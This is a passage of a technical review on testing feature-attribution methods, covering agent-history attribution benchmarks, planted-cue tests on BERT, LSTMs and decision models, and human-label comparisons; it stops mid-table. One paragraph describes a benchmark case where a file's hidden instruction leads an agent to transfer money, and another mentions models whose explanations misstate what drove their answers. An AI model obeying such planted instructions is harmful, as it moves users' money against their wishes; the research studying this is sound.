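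Reviewers label exactly one source for each question, the point where the relevant basis for the action "first becomes operative". They also label the later steps that carry this basis to the action. For the policy question about the cancellation, the source is the rule, and the later steps are the request for confirmation and the customer's yes.

GPT-5.6 proposed the labels and people checked them. Two experienced reviewers agreed on 106 of the 109 questions that both examined (97.2%). Because they were judging a proposed answer, they could often have agreed by chance. If each had accepted a random 95% of the labels, they would have agreed about 90% of the time. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, three annotators had to find the decisive step themselves. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent at fault. The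 gap between the two studies doesn't measure the effect of seeing a proposed answer, because alpha corrects for chance and raw agreement doesn't, and because diagnosing a failure may be harder than tracing a reservation number. But the 97.2% doesn't show how often two people would independently name the same step.

The reviewers also flagged 246 of the 1,396 questions (17.6%) because another source was plausible, and settled these by discussion. Such choices can be close. In one of the benchmark's published examples, a customer gives an email address, the agent looks it up and finds no account, the customer offers a second address, and the agent runs the lookup again. The question is why the agent repeated the lookup. The label is the first lookup, but a reader might name the error message or the second address instead. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats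 such disagreements as a sign that a failure has several valid explanations, and keeps them in its data.

### How often the top score matches the label

Liu and colleagues set aside 100 questions about GPT-4.1's actions for tuning and used the other 1,041 for the main comparison. GPT-4.1 is available only through OpenAI's API, which gives no access to gradients, so all the scores come from *stand-ins*, three small open models that read the same history. Leave-one-out, for example, uses the probability that a stand-in gives to the action GPT-4.1 took.

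Liu and colleagues' own method combines a gradient with a measure of similarity in meaning:

1. Use the question to write an alternative to the action. If the question is about the reservation number, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number.
2. Ask the stand-in to choose between the two, and compute how strongly it favours the real action. Do this with the options in both orders and call the average *J*.
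3. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the history, take the L1 norm of the gradient of *J*.
4. Multiply this by exp(*R*/*τ*), where *R* is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the question's main words.
5. Add up the results in each step and divide by the square root of the number of tokens.

The similarity in point 4 depends only on the wording of the history and the question, and *τ* sets how strongly it affects a token's weight. A token whose similarity is higher by 0.2 gets 7.4 times the weight for Qwen and Granite, where *τ* is 0.1, but only 1.2 times the weight for SmolLM, where *τ* is 1.

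These are the shares of questions for which each method ranked the labelled source first.

| Stand-in | Leave-one-out | ContextCite | Gradient with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 45.2% | 42.4% | 37.8% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 32.5% | 37.6% | 57.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 34.3% | 36.9% | 53.5% |

The gradient method came last on Qwen and led by a wide margin on the other two stand-ins. It also needed less computation, with three passes through the model per question compared with about 41 for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite. When Liu and colleagues left out the flagged questions, all nine figures rose and the order of the methods stayed the same for each stand-in. Qian and colleagues' step-by-step gain did worst, at 25.9%, 0.1% and 6.5%. On Granite it ranked the labelled source first only once but placed it in the top three for 42% of questions, which suggests that some other step,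 perhaps the opening one, nearly always ranked first.

The comparison favours the gradient method because leave-one-out and ContextCite do not use the question. They give the same ranking for every question about an action, so if two questions have different labelled sources, each method can rank the labelled source first for at most one of them. Liu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, which helps to show how much this advantage matters. The next table gives the mean reciprocal rank, an average in which a question counts 1 if the labelled source comes first, 1/2 if second, and so on.

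| Method | Qwen | Granite | SmolLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of leave-one-out and ContextCite | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.496 |
| Gradient, without the question | 0.370 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Gradient, with the question's alternative action | 0.501 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| The same, with similarity | 0.571 | 0.694 | 0.668 |

On Granite and SmolLM, the gradient agreed with the reviewers' labels better than leave-one-out did, even without the similarity term, which gives more weight to words that resemble the question. On Qwen, the gradient was far behind without that term and overtook leave-one-out only when it was added. Part of the agreement with the labels therefore comes from matching the input's text to the question's, as a search engine would.

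### Relevance and influence

Liu and colleagues define the label by the visible history and call it "distinct from causal attribution" over the agent's internal computation. A method could therefore match every label without identifying what caused the agent's action, and several of their results suggest that this is a real possibility.

One experiment kept the history and action fixed and changed only the question. Across 40 histories, the mean reciprocal rank of the original question's source fell from 0.671 to 0.355 when the method received a different valid question, while the new question's source scored 0.695. A reviewer would want the ranking to adapt to the question, but the agent acted before anyone asked, so its reasons can't depend on the question. Both rankings could still describe influences on the agent if the questions concern different parts of the action, such as the decision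 to cancel and the choice of reservation, but the similarity term can't be interpreted that way.

The stand-in models raise a more serious doubt about the labels. For the 255 questions about Qwen3.5-9B's actions, Liu and colleagues could compute scores on the acting model itself. Two Granite models used as stand-ins were much worse at reproducing the agent's recorded actions, but their gradient scores matched the labels better than the agent's own did. Liu and colleagues conclude that a useful stand-in doesn't need to behave like the agent. That is fair if the aim is to find the labelled step. But the same result means that the labels can't be used to test faithfulness, since the scores computed on the model that acted matched them less well.

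A stand-in model's scores can sometimes approximate another model's well. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, computed leave-one-out scores for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answering questions about Wikipedia passages. These scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and 0.88 with those from one with 1 billion. Models from other families did somewhat worse, and Qwen, Granite and SmolLM all belong to different families from GPT-4.1. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel also found that their shortcuts stayed closer to human annotations than to the large model's scores, so a method can continue to agree with people while becoming less faithful to the model.

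The history alone may not show which earlier step an action depended on. For example, a customer of an online shop asks the agent to find a new address in past orders. In step 12, a tool returns an address with the ZIP code 77242. The agent uses it to update an order in step 17 and the customer's account in step 18. When asked where the ZIP code in step 18 came from, Liu and colleagues' full system, which combines the three stand-ins, chose step 17, but the label is step 12, where the code first appeared. In 73.3% of its errors on questions about the origin of a value, the system chose a later mention instead of the first.

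Step 17 is plainly the wrong answer under the benchmark's rule. It could still be where GPT-4.1 copied the code from when it wrote step 18, because the code was available in both places. Only an experiment on GPT-4.1, such as changing the code in one place and running the step again, could show which it used. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object more generally that someone who labels a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of a failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. The same problem affects the policy rule in the airline example, because the agent may have asked for confirmation out of a habit acquired in training and might have done so with the rule deleted.

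### What an auditor needs

The best reply is that many audits aren't concerned with the model's internal reasons. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) imagine a company's agent that emails customer information to someone who should not have it. The auditor needs to establish what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that the record needed for this should cover actions such as tool calls, approvals and handovers between agents, and "not every latent model state".

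This is persuasive in the case of the cancellation. The agent had permission if the customer said yes before step 9, and step 8 shows whether the customer did, regardless of what the model computed. A method that quickly finds the rule, the approval and the origin of the reservation number in a long history is useful to the auditor, and Liu and colleagues' labels are a reasonable test of it. Liu and colleagues claim no more than this, and state that the recovered steps do not establish causal mechanisms in the acting model.

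The reply is weaker for questions about responsibility and prevention. An airline can't tell whether rewording its confirmation rule would change the agent's behaviour unless it knows whether the agent responds to the rule at all. Nian and colleagues themselves describe the responsibility question as tracing who actually caused an outcome, and say it remains largely unsolved when several agents are involved.

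How well the record shows causes also depends on the question. In one of the benchmark's banking cases, a file contains a hidden instruction to send money to a particular account, and the agent sends it. The file must have influenced the transfer, because the account number appears nowhere else in the earlier history and no model could plausibly have guessed it. The ZIP code must likewise have come from the tool's result, directly or through step 17. For a policy rule, the record shows that the rule applied and that the agent complied, but the rule may have had no effect. Liu and colleagues' full system matched 85.9% of the labels on policy questions and only 36.5% on questions about where a value came from, so one of its best results is on the questions where a match is the weakest evidence of what caused the agent's action.

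## Planted cues: tests in which the decisive input is known

The hidden instruction in the banking case was unusual because it had undoubtedly influenced the transfer. Researchers can create the same certainty on purpose by inserting a *planted cue*, a feature that the model has been shown to rely on. They then check whether an attribution method ranks it first. Sarpong and Commey point out that this gives a ground truth for what a model relies on, which "a human rationale alone cannot supply".

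### Teaching a model a rule

Bastings and colleagues set out the procedure for text classifiers in these steps:

1. Choose a cue and a rule. In the simplest version, the made-up token "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random positions, and label each copy by the rule, whatever the text itself says. Add the copies to the original data, which makes it 20% larger.
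3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the cue.
5. If the first model has learned the rule, compute importance scores for it and see whether the cue comes out on top.

In step 4, the models trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the labels right, and the models trained on the original data got 50%. The 50% result shows that nothing else in the texts predicts the label, so a model that is nearly always right must be using the cue. The models trained on mixed data also still worked as ordinary classifiers, since their accuracy on unaltered texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

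Two of the three rules need a pair of tokens. In the *token in context* rule, "#0" or "#1" counts only if a third special token is also present. In the *ordered pair* rule, both tokens always appear and the first one gives the label. For these rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted just one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't treat a strange token alone as a signal.

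In about half of the test texts, the cue and the review's own sentiment point to the same label, so even a highly accurate model might have given the same answer without the cue. The cue would then again be redundant, and a low score for it could be correct by the necessity test. Bastings and colleagues also ran the test with cues that always contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

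### A reversal between two models

The tests used BERT and an LSTM on short film-review sentences, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives precision at *k*, where *k* is the number of tokens in the cue. "Norm" is the L2 norm of the plain gradient, and "product" is gradient times input.

| Texts | Cue | BERT, norm | BERT, product | LSTM, norm | LSTM, product |
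|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| | token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| | ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Long reviews | single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| | ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Toxic comments | single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
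| | token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| | ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The norm scored 0.99 or more on BERT in seven of the nine settings, but only about 0.5 on the LSTM in six. Gradient times input found every single-token cue on the LSTM but did badly on BERT throughout. A developer who had tested the two methods on only one of these models would have chosen the wrong method for the other model.

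A precision of 0.5 on a two-token cue usually means that the method found one token and missed the other, sometimes ranking it much lower. For the ordered pair in long reviews, one had to read an average of 50 words down the LSTM's ranking to reach both tokens, compared with two for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

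Details that papers often leave out made as much difference as the choice of method. Taking the mean of BERT's gradient instead of its norm lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues attribute another group's result, which found single-token cues only 12% to 13% of the time, to its use of a mean. In long reviews, integrated gradients found the single token with a precision of 0.99 when the reference input was made of mask tokens, 0.59 when it was all zeros, and 0.28 when it was made of padding tokens. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 changed almost nothing, so these gaps come from how the score is defined, not from estimation error. LIME, with 3,000 altered copies of each text, had a precision of at least 0.98 on single tokens for both models, but only 0.59 to 0.88 on BERT's two-token cues.

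Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little. The gap between 0.99 and 0.50 is stronger evidence because it is large and recurs across datasets.

### Scrambling the labels

A model may not use a cue that predicts the label perfectly if something else predicts it equally well. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) identifies this flaw in earlier tests. In 2020, Adebayo and others built a set of dog and bird pictures in which the background always matched the animal, and they expected correct scores to fall on the background. But a model trained on those pictures could classify them using either the animal or the background alone. Zhou and colleagues similarly criticize *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which treated a foreground object that matched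 the label as important, though the model could have relied on the background alone.

Their remedy is to flip some of the original labels at random first. Each photograph keeps its label with probability *r* and otherwise gets the opposite one. A model that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). They then alter each photograph according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive. A model that clearly exceeds this limit must be using the alteration. With *r* = 0.5 and 200 test photographs, the chance of reaching 95% accuracy by luck is less than one in 10⁴³.

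Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers this way on pairs of similar bird species, using watermarks, blurring, and changes of brightness, hue or pixel noise. For the 70 or so that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all of the importance should have fallen inside the altered region, but no method consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, with 69% of its total score in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. The scores also mostly did not shift towards the cue during training as the models came to depend on it.

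This measure is strict because it adds up the absolute scores of some 50,000 pixels, so many tiny errors outside the region can outweigh a clear peak inside it. Testing whether the top-ranked pixels lay in the region would have been more lenient and closer to how people read a heatmap.

Values of *r* above 0.5 allow a test of partial reliance. Let *A*(*S*) be the model's accuracy when only the parts in *S* are available, with *M* for the altered region and *O* for the rest of the photograph. If the full model is nearly perfect, the Shapley value of *M* is

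$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[A(M) - A(\varnothing) + A(M,O) - A(O)\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - 0.5 + 1 - r\big].$$

The total to divide is 0.5, so the region should get a share of at least 1.5 − *r*, or 70% when *r* = 0.8. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as *r* rose, roughly as the formula predicts, but its shares for the other alterations showed no such trend. The comparison is loose because SHAP divides up one output, while the formula divides up accuracy over a dataset.

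The text experiments used a cue that no reader would think of highlighting. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with an attention layer exceeded 97% accuracy, so it must have been relying on the articles. Yet articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention. Models that first select some words and then classify from those words alone selected almost nothing but articles. But when Zhou and colleagues added other articles unrelated to the label, these models often selected some of them too.

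The methods also found the presence of a cue more easily than its absence. If positive examples carry a watermark and negative ones don't, the missing watermark is a good reason for a negative answer. The score should then fall on the empty corner, but the methods often missed it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports the same asymmetry for features inside a small language model, GPT-2. The study compared pairs of sentences that differed by one piece of sentiment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores located an inserted piece at 0.79 and a deleted one at 0.52.

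### Cues that nobody suspects

The experimenter in these tests knows which cue to look for, which a developer worried about shortcuts usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the developer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They trained models on data in which one class carried a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

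To test whether a model relied on a cue, the researchers took images that lacked the cue and that the model had assigned to another class, added the cue, and counted how often the model's answer switched to the cue's class. They classed a model as relying on the cue if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three cues and every class.

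They then compared heatmaps from four gradient-based methods using a similarity index, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation passes only positive signals back through the network. These are the figures for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
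|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant model on tagged images, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two models with each other, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Someone who already suspected the tag could have confirmed it from the first row, but the scores in the second row are only slightly lower, even though the normal model ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71). A bright tag on a dark X-ray has sharp edges, and some of these methods may respond to edges whether or not the model uses them. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew to look for it.

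Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the third row that ordinary images would not alert a user to the problem. By their own scale, though, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so three of the methods produced different maps for the two models. The difference would help only someone who had a normal model for comparison, and even then it wouldn't reveal the tag, which is not in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It states in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown cues, and it proposes a measure of this that applies to every kind of explanation.

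The experiment with people supports the pessimistic reading. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not participants had been warned about such cues. The heatmaps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Only one method, which scores concepts that the user has to name in advance, lowered the median to 2, and only among participants who had been warned.

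### Highlights, metrics and planted rules on the same models

BERT, the LSTM and these image classifiers are now old, so the 2022 rankings of methods are mainly of historical interest. In November 2026, Delaunay applied the same idea to *decision models*, language models that return a probability for each answer in a list in a single pass, without generating text. The study is especially useful here because it compares scores with human highlights, grades them with faithfulness metrics and tests them on planted rules, all in one family of models. It covers only removal-based scores.

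The comparison with people used one model, Tev1-0.8B, and up to 60 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, counting only those the model classified correctly. The highlight for each pair was the set of words that at least two of three annotators had marked, and each method selected the same number of words. The table shows the results beside the faithfulness metrics for the same 60 pairs.

| Method | Overlap with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
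|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.59** | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.28 | **0.79** |
| LIME | 0.58 | **0.66** | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.57 | **0.66** | **0.20** | **0.26** | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 0.57 | **0.66** | **0.20** | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Leave-one-out agreed most closely with people but did worst of the four real methods on comprehensiveness and deletion. Delaunay calls this a classic case of the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. But its lead in overlap is tiny, and with so few sentence pairs it could easily be chance. Leave-one-out also had the best insertion score, although Delaunay states in an appendix that the other three methods beat it in every setting. On six models together, both versions of KernelSHAP clearly beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness and deletion. From the metrics alone, one could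 still argue that leave-one-out was better at a different task.

The study also used invented emergency notes, which mixed signs of serious illness with filler and sometimes with an alarming but irrelevant detail. On up to 40 of these notes, 55% of leave-one-out's top words fell in the sentences that described real signs, compared with 48% for KernelSHAP and 33% for random words. This result is closer to another comparison with human opinion than to a planted-cue test, because the signs Delaunay planted came from a triage guideline and nobody had established that the model relied on them. Tev1-0.8B chose the right level of urgency for only 62% of the full set of 300 notes.

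Delaunay planted the rules by putting an instruction in the question instead of training the model. A typical note described a minor sunburn and contained the out-of-place word "saffron". The question told the model to classify any note that mentioned "saffron" as an emergency, regardless of symptoms. Without such a rule, the models gave these notes less than a 2% chance of being emergencies. Other versions used two or three code words joined by OR, two joined by AND, a code word with different capitalization, or a lookalike such as "satin" beside "velvet".

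Some models often didn't follow the rules. Laya-421M, the most accurate of the seven on e-SNLI, followed the rule in none of the 300 cases when choosing among levels of urgency and in 7% when answering a yes/no question. Tev1-0.8B followed it in 23% and 55% of cases on the same two tasks. The five models with at least 3 billion parameters followed it in 85% to 96%. Without a check on whether models followed the rules, an attribution method that correctly gave Laya's code words a score of zero would have appeared to be wrong.

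Delaunay therefore computed scores only where the model had followed the rule. Following the rule is weaker evidence that the model used the code words than the check by Bastings and colleagues, because a model might answer "emergency" because of the instruction alone, whatever the note contained. The deletion results make that unlikely. With a single code word, leave-one-out always ranked it first, and removing the top-ranked words lowered the probability of the answer "emergency" by 0.83 on average. These are the precisions, pooled over six models.

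| Planted rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP on log-odds | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Different capitals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Either of two (OR) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Any of three (OR) | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Both of two (AND) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Lookalike present | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

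Leave-one-out failed under the OR rules, as expected from the two-cue arithmetic. LIME did even worse with three code words. Its score of 0.49 falls to 0.25 after the correction for chance. Both versions of KernelSHAP stayed at 0.97 or above. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure of leave-one-out in teams of AI agents. If every agent has an identical clone, removing one agent doesn't change the team's performance, so leave-one-out gives no credit to the agent or its clone.

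The answer key favours some senses of "decisive" over others, since it counts both code words as decisive although neither passes the necessity test. But leave-one-out also ranked filler above the code words in about a third of the available places, and filler isn't decisive in any of the four senses. That is a failure for someone trying to find out what a model responds to.

Comparison with the human highlights in e-SNLI did not reveal that leave-one-out breaks down when a text repeats itself. The likely reason is that these highlights are closer to the AND pattern, as Carton and colleagues found, and under AND leave-one-out does as well as KernelSHAP. A researcher who chose a method by its agreement with people on this dataset would have picked leave-one-out and had no way to notice the problem.

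### Finding the words but not the rule

A method can rank every code word correctly without showing how the words combine. Delaunay tested how much this matters by asking four other models to predict Tev1-0.8B's answers on 55 notes, 30 of which contained only some of the code words. The predicting models saw each note and a summary of an explanation, but not the rule.

Gemma4-31B, the largest of the four predictor models, predicted 80% of the answers correctly both with no explanation and with KernelSHAP scores on log-odds. In both conditions, it got all ten notes that contained only one word of an AND pair wrong. When Delaunay added the sign of the interaction between the code words, which distinguishes OR from AND, Gemma4-31B's accuracy rose to 98%, and it got all ten of those notes right. Nimble-9B improved from 75% to as much as 96%, while the other two models gained little or nothing.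 The sample is small and the predictors were language models, not people, but the result fits the two-cue arithmetic, in which either rule could produce equal credit.

Once a method has identified the right words, finding the sign takes relatively few model runs. Delaunay ran the model on all 32 combinations of each note's five top-ranked words. For two-word OR rules, this identified both the pair and the rule in 88% of cases when computed from probabilities and in 98% when computed from log-odds. For AND rules, probabilities did better, with 100% against 91% for log-odds. Choosing between probabilities and log-odds doesn't require knowing the rule in advance, because the four-call test described earlier gave the correct sign in at least 98% of cases.

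### Are planted cues too easy?

Planted cues such as "#0" don't occur in real film reviews, and natural reasons are rarely single words. *AttributionLab* (2023), which builds both its data and its networks by hand, grants that such settings "may appear primitive" but defends them as a controlled laboratory for testing methods before use. That defence holds when a method fails, because there is little reason to trust a method on a subtle argument if it can't find a single word that determines the label. Success on a simple cue, however, doesn't show that a method can handle a more complex one. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token cue in long reviews, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the cue needed a second token.

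*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) planted behaviours in language models and tried to extract the rules behind them from many outputs at once. Here too, behaviours triggered by one variable were generally easier to recover than those triggered by a combination of variables.

A method's failure on a planted cue can be misleading if it happens because the cue is unusual. The model did not learn a made-up token's embedding in its original training, and methods that multiply by the embedding might score the token too low for that reason alone. This could be part of why gradient times input did so badly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues note that one could use existing words instead, as long as the training data contained no counterexamples to the rule. Delaunay's code words were ordinary English words, though they were still out of place in a medical note.

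Another objection, raised in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023), is that a model may not learn a rule built into its data. If a method then misses the cue, either the method or the model could be at fault. One alternative is to test the method on a model simple enough to read, such as a linear formula, and take the correct scores from its terms. This removes the doubt about what the model learned, but the methods were designed for models that nobody can read, and each type of simple model needs its own definition of the correct scores. Checking whether the model relies on the cue seems better. This takes one extra test set, or a few hundred images with the cue pasted in, and Laya's results show why each model needs its own check.

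Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to any comparison with an ideal explanation, partly because a single prediction can have many competing explanations. They propose a measure that needs neither an answer key nor a test of how the output responds to important inputs. Their objection applies to answer keys presented as complete. A planted-cue test requires only that words the model has been shown to use rank above words that make no difference to it, and several good explanations can meet that requirement.

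Tests with planted cues are also harder to game than faithfulness metrics, because a method that optimizes its score has no access to the list of words the experimenter inserted. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compares this to an ordinary accuracy test, in which the model isn't given the correct labels.

### Carrying the result to another model

Given the reversal between BERT and the LSTM, a method's success on one model can't safely be taken as evidence about another. Current chatbots differ from classifiers even more than those two models differ from each other. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that work on classifiers could assume a fixed set of features and a stable link between input and output, and that neither holds when a model generates text. Each new word depends on both the prompt and the words the model has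 already produced. A score for those earlier words can be mistaken for a measure of the prompt's influence.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run". Before explaining a model, developers train a version of it that is guaranteed to use a known cue and try the planned attribution method on that version. The architecture and most of the data stay the same, which removes the largest source of doubt in the BERT and LSTM comparison. Some doubt remains, because the retrained version is a different model from the one in use and may have learned other patterns along with the cue.

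Delaunay's instructions avoid the retraining. The rule is part of the question, so one can test the model already in use and then ask it other questions. But the model may process a rule in the question differently from a habit learned in training, and hidden shortcuts are learned habits. A developer could run both tests. If a method passed both on the model in question, with redundant and combined cues, it would deserve some trust on ordinary inputs, though more for visible words than for reasons such as tone or a missing detail, which no planted word resembles.

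## What labels a test of agreement would need

To grade scores on ordinary inputs, where nobody has planted a cue, researchers need labels for features that were already there. A label is independent evidence about a score only if it meets three conditions:

- Researchers fix the label before anyone sees the scores.
- The label does not come from the operation that produces the scores.
- The label concerns this model, not just the task.

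Reviewers should mark the words before they see the attribution scores, because a reviewer who sees the scores first will probably mark the same words. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked people to edit hotel reviews to lower a classifier's confidence, with some words highlighted by an attribution method. With LIME, the top-scored 20% of words received 67% of people's first substitutions, compared with about 20% if the highlighting had no influence. People followed LIME's highlights even though these did not help them lower the classifier's confidence.

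How a test alters the text matters because a metric can favour a particular method. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* points out that one can invent a metric that ranks any chosen method first, such as closeness to that method's own scores. Ordinary metrics can do this by accident. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, compared three methods on film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg averages over likely replacements for it, and HEDGE blanks out everything around a phrase. The method that scored best depended on how the test altered the text.

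| Method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words | Test blanks unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method won the test that most resembled it.

Ju and colleagues also show why a label about the task isn't enough. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about passages, then replaced the questions with blanks. The model gave the same answer 64% of the time. Nearly any reader would call the question essential, but the model didn't need it for most of these answers.

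### How the candidates compare

| Candidate label | Fixed before the scores? | Separate from the scoring operation? | About this model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human highlight | yes | yes | no |
| Highlight by someone who has watched the model | yes, if the scores are hidden | yes | partly |
| Measured effect of realistic edits | yes, if people write the edits first | mostly | yes |
| Success at predicting the model's new answers | only the model's answers | yes | yes |

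An ordinary highlight fails only the last condition, but that is enough to make it unsuitable as a reference label for testing faithfulness. The other three candidates all use the model's behaviour in some way.

### Reviewers who have watched the model

Someone who has seen a model respond to many edited inputs might learn what the model relies on. Arora and colleagues' study tests this idea well, although they designed it to compare explanations. Their 173 participants worked with classifiers that separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each of 30 reviews, a participant guessed the classifier's answer, then edited the text and saw how the answer and confidence changed. The average participant saw the classifier respond to about 225 different texts.

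This experience did not make them good at predicting it. For a BERT classifier, people guessed correctly 57.1% of the time without highlights, 56.4% with highlights from LIME during training and 56.6% with highlights from integrated gradients. Random guessing would give 50%.

During training, one group saw lists of the words most strongly associated with each answer, taken from a simple linear model that imitated BERT. In later tests without the lists, the group's edits lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for people who had received no explanations. But the group's guesses were no better, at 55.7%. People can apparently learn which words affect a model's confidence without learning how all the words in a review combine.

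Detecting fake reviews is unusually hard for people, who are only around 60% accurate, so observing a model may work better on more familiar tasks. But watching a model isn't enough to make someone a reliable judge of which inputs decided its output. Researchers would first have to check that person's marks against the measured effects of the inputs, and once they have those measurements, the measurements are the better label.

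### Measured effects of realistic edits

A realistic edit replaces a feature with something that could plausibly have appeared there. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) used such edits to test importance scores in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*. In one example, the model had to answer whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in the two descriptions, as most readers would. Ye and colleagues then changed one or both of these words to "romance", and the model still answered yes every time.

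They did the same for 50 yes/no questions, writing a set of alternatives for each and labelling the question by whether the model's answer ever changed. They then added up the scores of the edited words and predicted a change if the total exceeded a threshold. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients each predicted the label correctly for 72% of the questions, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common label and 64% for a rule based on the model's confidence. Ye and colleagues' method, which scores pairs of words, reached 84%.

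The scores therefore contain some information about what happens under realistic edits, but probably less than 72% suggests. Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best result on the same 50 questions, and with so few questions the 95% margin of error is about ±12 points. In a larger test of 276 questions, where the edits added misleading sentences, the three methods reached only 62% to 68%, against 52% for guessing, as before.

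Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured the effects of whole concepts, such as a person's wealth or a patient's vital signs. They had GPT-4o write versions of a question in which one concept had a different value or was missing. If *V* is the set of alternatives for concept *C* in question *x*, its effect is

$$\text{effect}(C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c' \in V} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\text{answer} \mid x \text{ with } c')\,\|\,P(\text{answer} \mid x)\big).$$

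The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*ₖₗ, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals 0 when they are identical. If an edit shifts the probabilities of two answers from 90% and 10% to 50% each, the effect is 0.51.

Matton and colleagues used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical exams. They sampled 50 answers to each version of a question from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then compared each concept's effect on the answers with how often the models' written explanations cited it. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which is generally incompetent. These are the results for GPT-4o.

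| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
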